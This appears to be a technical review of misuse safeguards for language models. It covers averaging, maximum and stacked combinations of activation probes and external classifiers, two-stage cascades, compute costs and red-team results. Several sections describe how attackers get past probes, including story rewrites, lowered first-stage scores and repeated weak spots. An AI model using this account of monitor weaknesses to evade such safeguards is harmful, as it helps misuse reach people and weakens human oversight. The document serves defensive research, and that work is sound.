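|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1.00 | 18% |
| Average of two, r = 0.9 | 0.95 | 16% |
| Average of two, r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 6% |
| Average of two, r = 0 | 0.50 | 0.5% |

A second classifier that mostly repeats the first one's mistakes is therefore hardly worth running, however accurate it is.

The second classifier also has to be reasonably good. Suppose its errors are 1.5 times as large as the first one's, with a correlation of 0.5. An equal-weight average then has 1.19 times the error variance of the better classifier alone. The best weights are about 0.86 for the better classifier and 0.14 for the weaker one, and they reduce the variance only to 0.96 times the better classifier's. If the correlation is 0.67 or more, the weaker classifier should get no positive weight.

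### Anthropic's test of three pairs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the effect on the same roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges they used to compare probe designs. They had three classifiers to combine: the all-layer linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a smaller external classifier about a third its size. They again set the threshold for each classifier and each combination so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat.

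The probe and the Haiku classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, substantially lower than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers gave only a modest improvement over using one. The smaller classifier also adds about a third to the Haiku classifier's compute, while the probe adds almost nothing.

A large drop from the probe's own attack success rate of about 1.4% is unlikely to be due to chance. The modest gain from the external pair is less certain, especially because red-teamers often send many variants of one attack. The 7,000 exchanges therefore contain fewer than 7,000 independent tests.

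Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weight α separately for each pair, using the same exchanges on which they report the results. This favors the combinations over the single classifiers, which had no weight to tune. The advantage is probably small, because equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the Haiku classifier and would have given nearly the same result without tuning.

The variance formula helps explain why the exact weights matter so little. If the two scores are equally noisy and have a correlation of 0.5, an equally weighted average has 75% of a single score's variance. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 raise that to 75.25%, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 raise it to 79%. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the logits without describing any rescaling, so equal weights could work only because the two scales were already similar, which may not be true of another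 pair of classifiers.

### What the correlation tells us

To explain the result, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues computed Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two classifiers rank the red-teaming exchanges by score. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers. The researchers conclude that the probe picks up signals that the external classifiers miss, although all three were trained on the same kind of data.

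The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because it compares scores rather than errors. Two perfect classifiers would rank exchanges very similarly despite making no errors, and adding random noise to one classifier's scores would lower the correlation without adding useful information. The drop in attack success is stronger evidence, since noise would not have produced it.

Counting shared misses would be a more direct check. Two classifiers that each miss 2% of 7,000 harmful exchanges miss 140 each. They would share about 3 of those misses if their errors were independent, and all 140 if their errors were identical. A developer can count shared misses from saved scores before combining the classifiers, as long as both run at the same false positive rate.

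The test also doesn't show which property of the probe makes it a good partner. The probe differs from the Haiku classifier in several ways at once:

- It reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model.
- It is linear, while the classifier is a whole language model fine-tuned for the task.
- It learned from graded scores produced by a classifier based on Sonnet 4.

The smaller external classifier was also weaker than the probe, which alone would make it less useful to combine with the Haiku classifier. A separate classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might complement the Haiku classifier as well as the probe does, but it would require much more compute. Testing that pair would show whether the benefit comes from using a probe or from using a second, larger model.

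The choice of attacks may also have favored the probe. The red-teamers wrote them before the combination existed, when most of Anthropic's red-teaming had targeted systems guarded by external classifiers. If these attacks came from that work, the red-teamers were trying to fool external classifiers and had no reason to try to fool a probe. The attacks would then overrepresent blind spots that the two external classifiers share. Attackers who face the combined system can search for weaknesses in both parts.

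Averaging could reduce the probe's extra false alarms on harmless scientific requests, because the external classifier's score can lower the average. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report the combination's flag rate on those requests.

Running both classifiers on every exchange also loses the compute and time that the probe alone would save. The system has to wait for the external classifier, which scores an answer in batches of tokens, before it can calculate the average. Anthropic's deployed safeguard avoids most of this extra compute and delay by averaging the scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, only for exchanges that the probe has flagged as suspicious.

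### A probe and a head on the same model

Anthropic always paired the probe with a separate language model that processed the text separately. A classifier head would need much less extra computation, because it reuses the guarded model's computation. No published test appears to average a probe's score with that of a head on the same model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues came closest in 2025, when they trained several probes and retrained-layer heads on one Claude model, but they compared them instead of averaging their scores.

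The gain from such a pair is likely to be smaller because the probe and the head depend on the same activations. If those activations misrepresent a disguised request, both classifiers receive misleading evidence. Suppose 70% of each classifier's error variance comes from this shared source and the rest is independent. The correlation between their errors is then 0.7, and averaging removes only 15% of the variance. Adding more heads to the same model can't remove the shared part.

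An external classifier processes the text separately, so it avoids some of these shared errors, but not all, since it and the probe may have been trained on the same mislabeled examples.

A probe and a classifier head on the guarded model could both miss a misuse attempt that the model misunderstands. This may be less dangerous than it sounds, because a model that can't decode a request usually can't answer it usefully. Requests that the guarded model understands and its monitor doesn't are more dangerous, and a small external classifier is more likely to misunderstand these than a head on the guarded model is.

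A linear probe and a retrained layer may also use the shared activations differently. The probe takes a weighted sum of them at each token, while the retrained layer can compare tokens across the whole prompt and also uses an appended question.

Some indirect evidence comes from the two-stage systems that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built, which did not average the stages' scores. A probe, a head or a small classifier screened the prompts, and a fully retrained copy of the largest model judged those it passed on. The pair was often slightly better than the retrained copy alone, which the researchers attribute to uncorrelated errors. Suppose the first stage passes on 99% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the second stage's, it removes 80% of the second stage's false alarms and loses 1% of the attacks the second stage would have caught.

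Averaging helped even though the probes and heads in these tests started from the same model as the second stage, so sharing a model doesn't seem to make classifiers' errors identical. But the gain was slight, and the second stage had retrained every layer, so it had less in common with a probe than a one-layer head would.

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) provides another hint from a very different task. It uses probes on image generators to recognize models that someone has specialized to produce child sexual abuse material. For two of the generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, combining probes from several layers beat the best single layer on every reported measure. Although all the probes for a generator read the same network, their errors must have differed somewhat for the combination to help. The comparison probably overstates the gain, because it uses the best of several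 combination methods for each generator, apparently chosen on the same test models.

A developer who already runs both a probe and a head can easily test averaging their scores, since this requires no further training. A useful test compares the average with the head alone on held-out attacks, at the same false positive rate. Anthropic's result alone does not justify expecting a large gain from this pair.

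### Taking the maximum instead

Another way to combine classifiers is to flag a text if either one does, which is equivalent to taking the higher score after rescaling. This rule depends on where each scale starts as well as on its spread, because adding a constant to one classifier's scores makes its score the higher one more often. Alfano and colleagues handle a similar problem within a single classifier. They set separate thresholds for user requests and for the model's actions, subtract the relevant threshold from each chunk's score, and take the highest result in the session.

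Neither rule is better for every attack. The table continues the invented example, assuming that the classifiers' errors are independent and the total false positive rate is 0.1%. In the last column, one classifier cannot detect the attack at all and scores it like a harmless text.

| Rule | Missed when both classifiers detect signs of harm | Missed when only one does |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 60% |
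| Maximum | 6% | 24% |
| The unaffected classifier alone | 18% | 18% |

Averaging combines the evidence when both classifiers' scores are somewhat raised, while taking the maximum ignores the lower score. If an attacker has fooled one classifier, its low score lowers the average and makes the misuse harder to detect. Taking the maximum hurts detection much less in this case, but it still does worse than the unaffected classifier alone, because each classifier needs a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

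Published error rates give some idea of how the maximum would work on real prompts. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash for a verdict rather than a score, so they had no score to average with their probe's logit. But a system can still flag whatever either classifier flags. Such a system can't miss more attacks than whichever classifier misses fewer, and its false alarm rate lies between the higher of the two classifiers' rates and their sum. The table applies these limits to Flash and the rolling attention probe.

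| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe | Flag if either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| Short security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% to 20.8% |
| Security conversations | 19.7% | 11.5% | 19.7% to 31.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | At most 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | At most 2.4% |
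| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | At most 20.7% |

The probe is better on known jailbreaks and Flash is better on stories, so the combined system would do at least as well as the better classifier on each. But it would also raise more false alarms, particularly on legitimate security work. Kramár and colleagues instead combined the two by having Flash classify only the cases where the probe's score is inconclusive.

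Requiring both classifiers to flag a text produces no more false alarms than using only the classifier that raises fewer, but it misses every attack that either one misses.

### Training a combiner

A developer can also train a small model to combine the scores, a method known as stacking. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the two logits:

z = a₁ z₁ + a₂ z₂ + c

The combiner learns the weights for the two scores and corrects for their different scales at the same time. It must be trained on texts that neither classifier was trained on. A classifier that has memorized its own training texts looks more reliable on them than it is on new texts, so the combiner would give it too much weight.

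Neither averaging nor stacking is clearly better overall on the available evidence. In *Evaluation without Generation*, averaging the probes' probabilities worked best for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while stacking worked best for SDXL. For Anthropic's pair, tuning α was similar to using a linear combiner and barely improved on equal weights.

A nonlinear combiner could learn rules that no fixed weights can express, such as giving the probe less weight on long prompts or giving more weight to whichever score is unusually high. Training it would take many more labeled attacks than fitting a single weight, and those attacks would have to resemble future ones. If one classifier is nearly always right on old attacks, the combiner may learn to give the other almost no weight, even when a new attack makes the other's score useful. Equal weights on rescaled logits are a sensible starting point, and a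 trained combiner should replace them only if it does better on attacks from people whose earlier attempts were not used to train it.

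## Placing probes in a two-stage safeguard and testing it under attack

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute decides which cases to pass to one that uses more. The idea predates language models, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a low-compute first layer rejected the vast majority of candidates. A probe is an obvious first stage for misuse detection because running it on every exchange takes almost no compute.

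### What a cascade costs

Let C₁ be the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, C₂ the cost of running the second stage on all traffic, and e the escalation rate. The cascade then costs

C = C₁ + e C₂

Anthropic's first cascade had no probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 for the second stage and used a model about a third as expensive for the first, which escalated about 10% of traffic. If C₂ is 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, matching the paper's figure. Escalating less would have saved little, because the first stage alone costs 0.33.

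A probe removes this floor. In Anthropic's later system, C₁ is close to zero and the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the compute required is about 0.055. This is about one-eighth of 0.43, consistent with the published reduction of roughly 8 times.

The paper also reports 40-fold and 100-fold reductions, which are measured against different baselines. The 100-fold figure comes from stored exchanges rather than live traffic.

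| Saving | Compared with | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | The cascade of two external classifiers | Production |
| 18 times (implied by the 5.5%) | The Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything | Production |
| 40 times | An older classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, on everything | Production |
| 100 times | The Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything | Saved exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

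The 18-fold and 100-fold savings are measured against the same baseline, so they differ only in how much the probe escalates. A 100-fold saving means that the second stage does about 1% of the work it would do on all traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found this saving in a test where they varied the escalation threshold, and the cascade still stopped more attacks at that threshold than the Haiku classifier alone. The production system, with its 18-fold saving, escalates several times as much, which may reflect a more cautious threshold, a different mix of texts, or both. An 18-fold saving is the more realistic estimate for a developer whose alternative is to run one good classifier on everything.

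The 40-fold saving includes an improvement that has nothing to do with probes. The published costs imply that running the newer classifier on everything would cost about 2.3 times less than running the older one. Multiplying 2.3 by 18 gives roughly the published figure. (The paper credits the newer classifier with a threefold reduction, which doesn't quite fit its other numbers.)

The formula treats all exchanges as equally long. If escalated exchanges have twice the average number of tokens, the compute estimate of 0.055 becomes 0.11. This could easily happen, since a longer exchange gives the probe's score more chances to cross the threshold. A classifier triggered partway through an answer also has to read the exchange from the beginning. A developer should therefore measure the share of tokens escalated as well as the share of exchanges.

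### The safeguard on Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score crosses the escalation threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier scores the exchange too, and the system bases its decision on the weighted average of the two logits.

Anthropic tested this system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of production exchanges. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the second step cleared about 99% of those.

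The table compares this system with the three Anthropic tested before it. Compute is relative to the oldest system. A high-risk vulnerability is again an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
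| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe cascade's large compute savings are well supported. If the oldest system in the table adds about as much compute as Anthropic's original safeguard (23.7%), the cascade adds 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

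The probe cascade refused 14 more exchanges per 100,000 than the cascade without a probe, an increase of about 40%. The probe may have caused the increase, because on its own it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. But the two cascades guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose users may ask different things. The probe cascade still had a lower refusal rate than the oldest system.

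### How much one vulnerability proves

The probe cascade has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the probe cascade runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand queries and includes the measured rates of all the other systems.

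These calculations treat queries as independent, but red-teamers often use many queries to refine one idea, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic also changed the questions and the way it paid participants between the second and third systems in the table.

The time needed to find an attack is similarly hard to interpret. The one vulnerability in the probe cascade took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out is longer than the fastest discovery in any other system. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

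The systems also differed in how well they resisted universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on most questions in a domain. In the strictest test, one attack must get the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Red-teamers found four such attacks on the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one on the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on either cascade.

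Such a result depends heavily on who is attacking. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The probe cascade faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks from the bounty program's participants. This makes a large loss of robustness unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the probe cascade is the hardest of the four to break.

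### One escalation threshold or two

Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one. Google DeepMind's cascade lets the probe do both. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, and the system

- treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's logit is at or below t₀
- treats it as an attack if the logit is at or above t₁
- asks a prompted language model if the logit is in between

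The best thresholds need not be at equal distances above and below the probe's usual decision threshold, because their metric penalizes a false alarm on ordinary traffic much more than a missed attack. Equal spacing is simpler, but it ties the two kinds of error together for no good reason. They therefore tried all pairs of thresholds on validation data and kept those with the lowest error for their cost. A developer can also get results between those of two pairs by choosing one of them at random for each prompt. For example, if one pair escalates 2% of prompts and the other 6%, using each for half the prompts gives an escalation rate of 4%, with an error halfway between the two.

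Deferring about 8% of cases from the selected probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. The paper also reports that a cascade beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. These two results probably describe different settings. Under the cost formula, deferring 8% of prompts of average length costs about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything, while 1/50 corresponds to deferring 2%. Alternatively, the deferred prompts may have been much shorter than average, since the test includes prompts of 900,000 tokens.

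The improvement in error is less certain than the saving. The error bars for most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into how the settings rank. They also drew the final curve by varying the deferral rate on the test data, which makes its best point look slightly better than it should. The curve uses the weighted error whose published values don't match its stated weights, so the best deferral rate could change if missed attacks counted for more.

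As a second stage, Flash was better than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the cost estimate left out the extra tokens that Pro generates while reasoning. Sending more cases to the language model eventually increased the error. This makes sense because Flash misses more known jailbreaks than the probe does, so it can overrule the probe when the probe is right.

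The upper threshold protects against that mistake. If the probe is very confident that a prompt is an attack, Flash cannot clear it. However, this means Flash also cannot correct the probe's most confident false alarms. Anthropic's weighted average is a compromise between the two approaches. A very high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score, but a strongly negative classifier score can still prevent a refusal.

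The upper threshold saves little compute in production because few cases are confident detections. Nearly all traffic is harmless, and the probe flagged only 0.7% of ordinary prompts even at its normal threshold. The amount of compute used therefore depends almost entirely on the lower threshold.

### Choosing the first stage for a budget

A better first stage can escalate fewer harmless cases while passing on the same share of attacks, but it may cost more to run. Whether this pays depends on the second stage. Replacing one first stage with another lowers the total cost only if

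increase in C₁ < decrease in e × C₂

In Anthropic's production system, escalation adds 5.5% of C₂ to the total compute. A new first stage that adds more than that can't reduce the total, even if it never escalates a harmless exchange. It would be worth adding only if it caught more attacks.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, the second stage was the fully retrained copy of the guarded model, which uses as much compute as the model itself. With a total compute budget B, the system can escalate a share e = (B − C₁) / C₂ of prompts, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute per prompt of the first and second stages. The table uses the study's figures to compare three first stages, with all compute given as a share of the guarded model's.

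| Total budget | Moving-average probe (0.1%) | Appended-question probe (3%) | One retrained layer (4.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% escalated | Over budget | Over budget |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 5.75% |
| 25% | 24.9% | 22.0% | 20.75% |

At a budget of 2%, the moving-average probe is the best of these options. It is also better than an external classifier that uses the full 2%, which was less accurate and would leave nothing for the second stage. At 5%, the retrained layer can escalate so little that it must make nearly every decision alone. At 10% or more, it becomes the stronger candidate because it is considerably more accurate and gives up only about four percentage points of escalation. The exact crossover depends on accuracy at the escalation threshold, and the figure for the retrained layer's overhead is only illustrative.

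Escalating only 1% of prompts to the full-size copy takes ten times as much compute as running the probe on all of them. Kramár and colleagues summarize the 2025 results by saying that a cascade got most of the language model's performance without using significantly more compute than the probe. That is true in absolute terms, since the extra compute is only a few percent, but not relative to the probe.

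According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 systems used a different kind of first stage, a fast classifier that only checked whether a text was about biology. Texts about biology then went to a second classifier that took more compute. A topic is easier to recognize than an intention, so this kind of filter may be harder to evade by claiming an innocent purpose. But it also escalates every harmless question about biology, so its escalation rate can't fall below that topic's share of traffic.

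### Getting past the first stage

The main objection to a cascade is that an attacker need only fool its weakest part. Both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's designs treat an exchange as harmless if the probe's score is low enough, and the second stage never sees it. If the first stage escalates or flags a share R₁ of attacks and the second stage catches a share R₂ of what it receives, a cascade with one threshold catches

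R = R₁ R₂

With R₁ at 90%, no second stage can bring the total above 90%.

R₁ can be much higher than the probe's recall as a stand-alone classifier, because the escalation threshold is much lower than a refusal threshold. The table illustrates this with the invented example from the discussion of averaging, in which harmless texts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1. It also includes an attacker who can lower the probe's score by 2.

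| Harmless texts above the threshold | Ordinary attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (refusal) | 18% | 86% |
| 5.5% (escalation) | 0.8% | 34% |

At an escalation rate of 5.5%, about one in 18 ordinary exchanges is escalated. To avoid escalation, an attack has to score below all of these, not just below the worst false alarms. A low threshold makes the attacker's job harder, but it doesn't solve the problem, as the 34% shows.

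The two stages therefore need different calibration. For the cascade without a probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold so that the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming passed it, and the second so that the classifier, used alone, flagged 0.1% of WildChat. If a developer sets the first threshold only by the second stage's cost, some attacks may never reach the second stage.

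Red-teaming gives some evidence that a weaker first stage doesn't necessarily weaken the whole system. The cascade of two external classifiers had almost the same vulnerability rate as the earlier single classifier, 0.0088 compared with 0.0089 per thousand queries. But these rates are based on only five and two discovered vulnerabilities, respectively, and the cascade had a newer second stage, which could have offset any loss from the weaker first stage.

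Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, GPQA Diamond, with and without the disguises from two jailbreaks that had worked against the oldest system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. So an attack that gets past the classifiers may still produce unreliable instructions. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers can look for ones that reduce accuracy less.

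Google DeepMind's results are the main reason for caution. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. Lowering the probe's threshold would send some of the attacks it missed to Flash, but Flash would miss some of those too.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a more elaborate attacker that revised its attempts after learning whether they had worked. It did not do significantly better than rewriting each request once. This is little evidence that the defences are strong, because a single rewrite already succeeded so often. The researchers present their classifiers as a supplement to strategies that act on users rather than on single prompts.

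A cascade can also send a random sample of the unescalated traffic to the second stage to find attacks that the probe misses. With Anthropic's escalation rate, sampling 1% of the remaining exchanges would raise the compute required from 0.055 to about 0.064. If an attacker sent 200 queries from one account and all of them got past the probe, the second stage would have an 87% chance of receiving at least one. If the second classifier recognized the attack, sampling could reveal a weakness that the attacker would otherwise keep using, though it wouldn't stop the first harmful answer.

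### Replayed attacks on Beam

Reflection AI tested its recurrent probe, ICP, without a second stage. In the replay of Gray Swan's attacks described earlier, ICP at its looser threshold cut the rate of successful, unflagged attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%.

ICP raised most of these flags before the model began its answer, early enough to block it. But Alfano and colleagues count any flag raised by the end of the response as a success, so the remaining flags may have come after the model had already written some harmful text.

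The result looks less impressive when counted by forbidden behavior. Before monitoring, at least one attack succeeded for 77 of the 88 behaviors tested. With ICP, at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 (18%). The attacker made about 176 attempts per behavior, but a real attacker may need only one to work.

The 87 unflagged successes involved only 16 of the 88 behaviors. If they had been spread at random, about 55 behaviors would have had at least one. This suggests that ICP has particular weak spots, which new training data might repair. An attacker who found them could also use them repeatedly.

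The attacker never saw ICP's decisions, so these figures show only that many jailbreaks that fool Beam don't fool a probe on its activations. How quickly someone could learn to fool both is an open question. An attacker who sees which requests the system blocks gets some of the feedback needed to do so.

The test results also suggest that a second stage could make ICP's looser threshold practical. At that threshold, ICP caught 94.1% of harmful sessions but flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, about one in 180. That false-alarm rate is high if flagged sessions are blocked outright, but very low if they are only escalated to a second stage. The stricter threshold reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.09% but caught only 80.2% of harmful sessions.

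A developer could instead keep the looser threshold and have Kimi K3 check the sessions that ICP flags. Kimi K3 alone caught 92.6% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.03% of the coding sessions. The cascade's recall must be between 86.7%, if the two never miss the same harmful session, and 92.6%, if Kimi K3 also misses every harmful session that ICP misses. Even the lower limit is higher than ICP's recall at its stricter threshold. The cascade would flag at most 0.03% of the coding sessions.

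The case is less clear for people who do security work. Many of the harmless sessions in the main test set resemble attacks. The published rates show only that the cascade would flag between 0% and 5.4% of all the harmless sessions in that set, depending on how often both classifiers raise false alarms on the same sessions. ICP at the stricter threshold flagged 1.0%. Kimi K3 also scored the coding sessions whole but the test sessions in chunks, so a developer would need to test the combination as it will run in production.

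### Probe designs in current systems

Several companies now use probes against misuse or have built them into the software that serves their models. The table, based on a comparison by Alfano and colleagues, lists the companies' published designs.

| Developer and model | Published probe design | What follows a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Linear, with a moving average over tokens | An external classifier scores the exchange, and the system averages the logits |
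| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Small neural network, attention within short windows, then a maximum | In the published tests, Flash judges uncertain cases |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Small neural network, then fixed-query attention with decay | The system pauses the answer while a separate check decides |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Small neural network, then a recurrent memory | In the published tests, no second stage |

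A published design may differ from the one used in a product. Anthropic's paper describes the system deployed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but later Claude models may use something else. Kramár and colleagues say only that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed against cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI described its probe design in a research post separate from the GPT-5.6 system card, so the two may not match exactly. Reflection AI has integrated ICP into SGLang and vLLM and published instructions for using it, but its paper reports results from benchmarks and replayed attacks, not from live blocking.

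The developers also plan to use flags differently. Reflection AI wants the system to steer the model toward a safe response after a harmful request, which requires a probe whose score falls again once the model refuses. A cascade that only decides whether to refuse an exchange needs that precision less, because its second stage rereads the context.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and described them in *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*, published in October 2026. Alfano and colleagues cite it as recent work that integrates probes into an inference engine, and note that Goodfire has not released the integration openly. Goodfire's work shows that a company serving another developer's model can add this kind of safeguard itself, as long as it runs the model where it can read the activations. A company that uses the model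 only through another provider's interface has to rely on that provider's probe or on an external classifier that reads the text.
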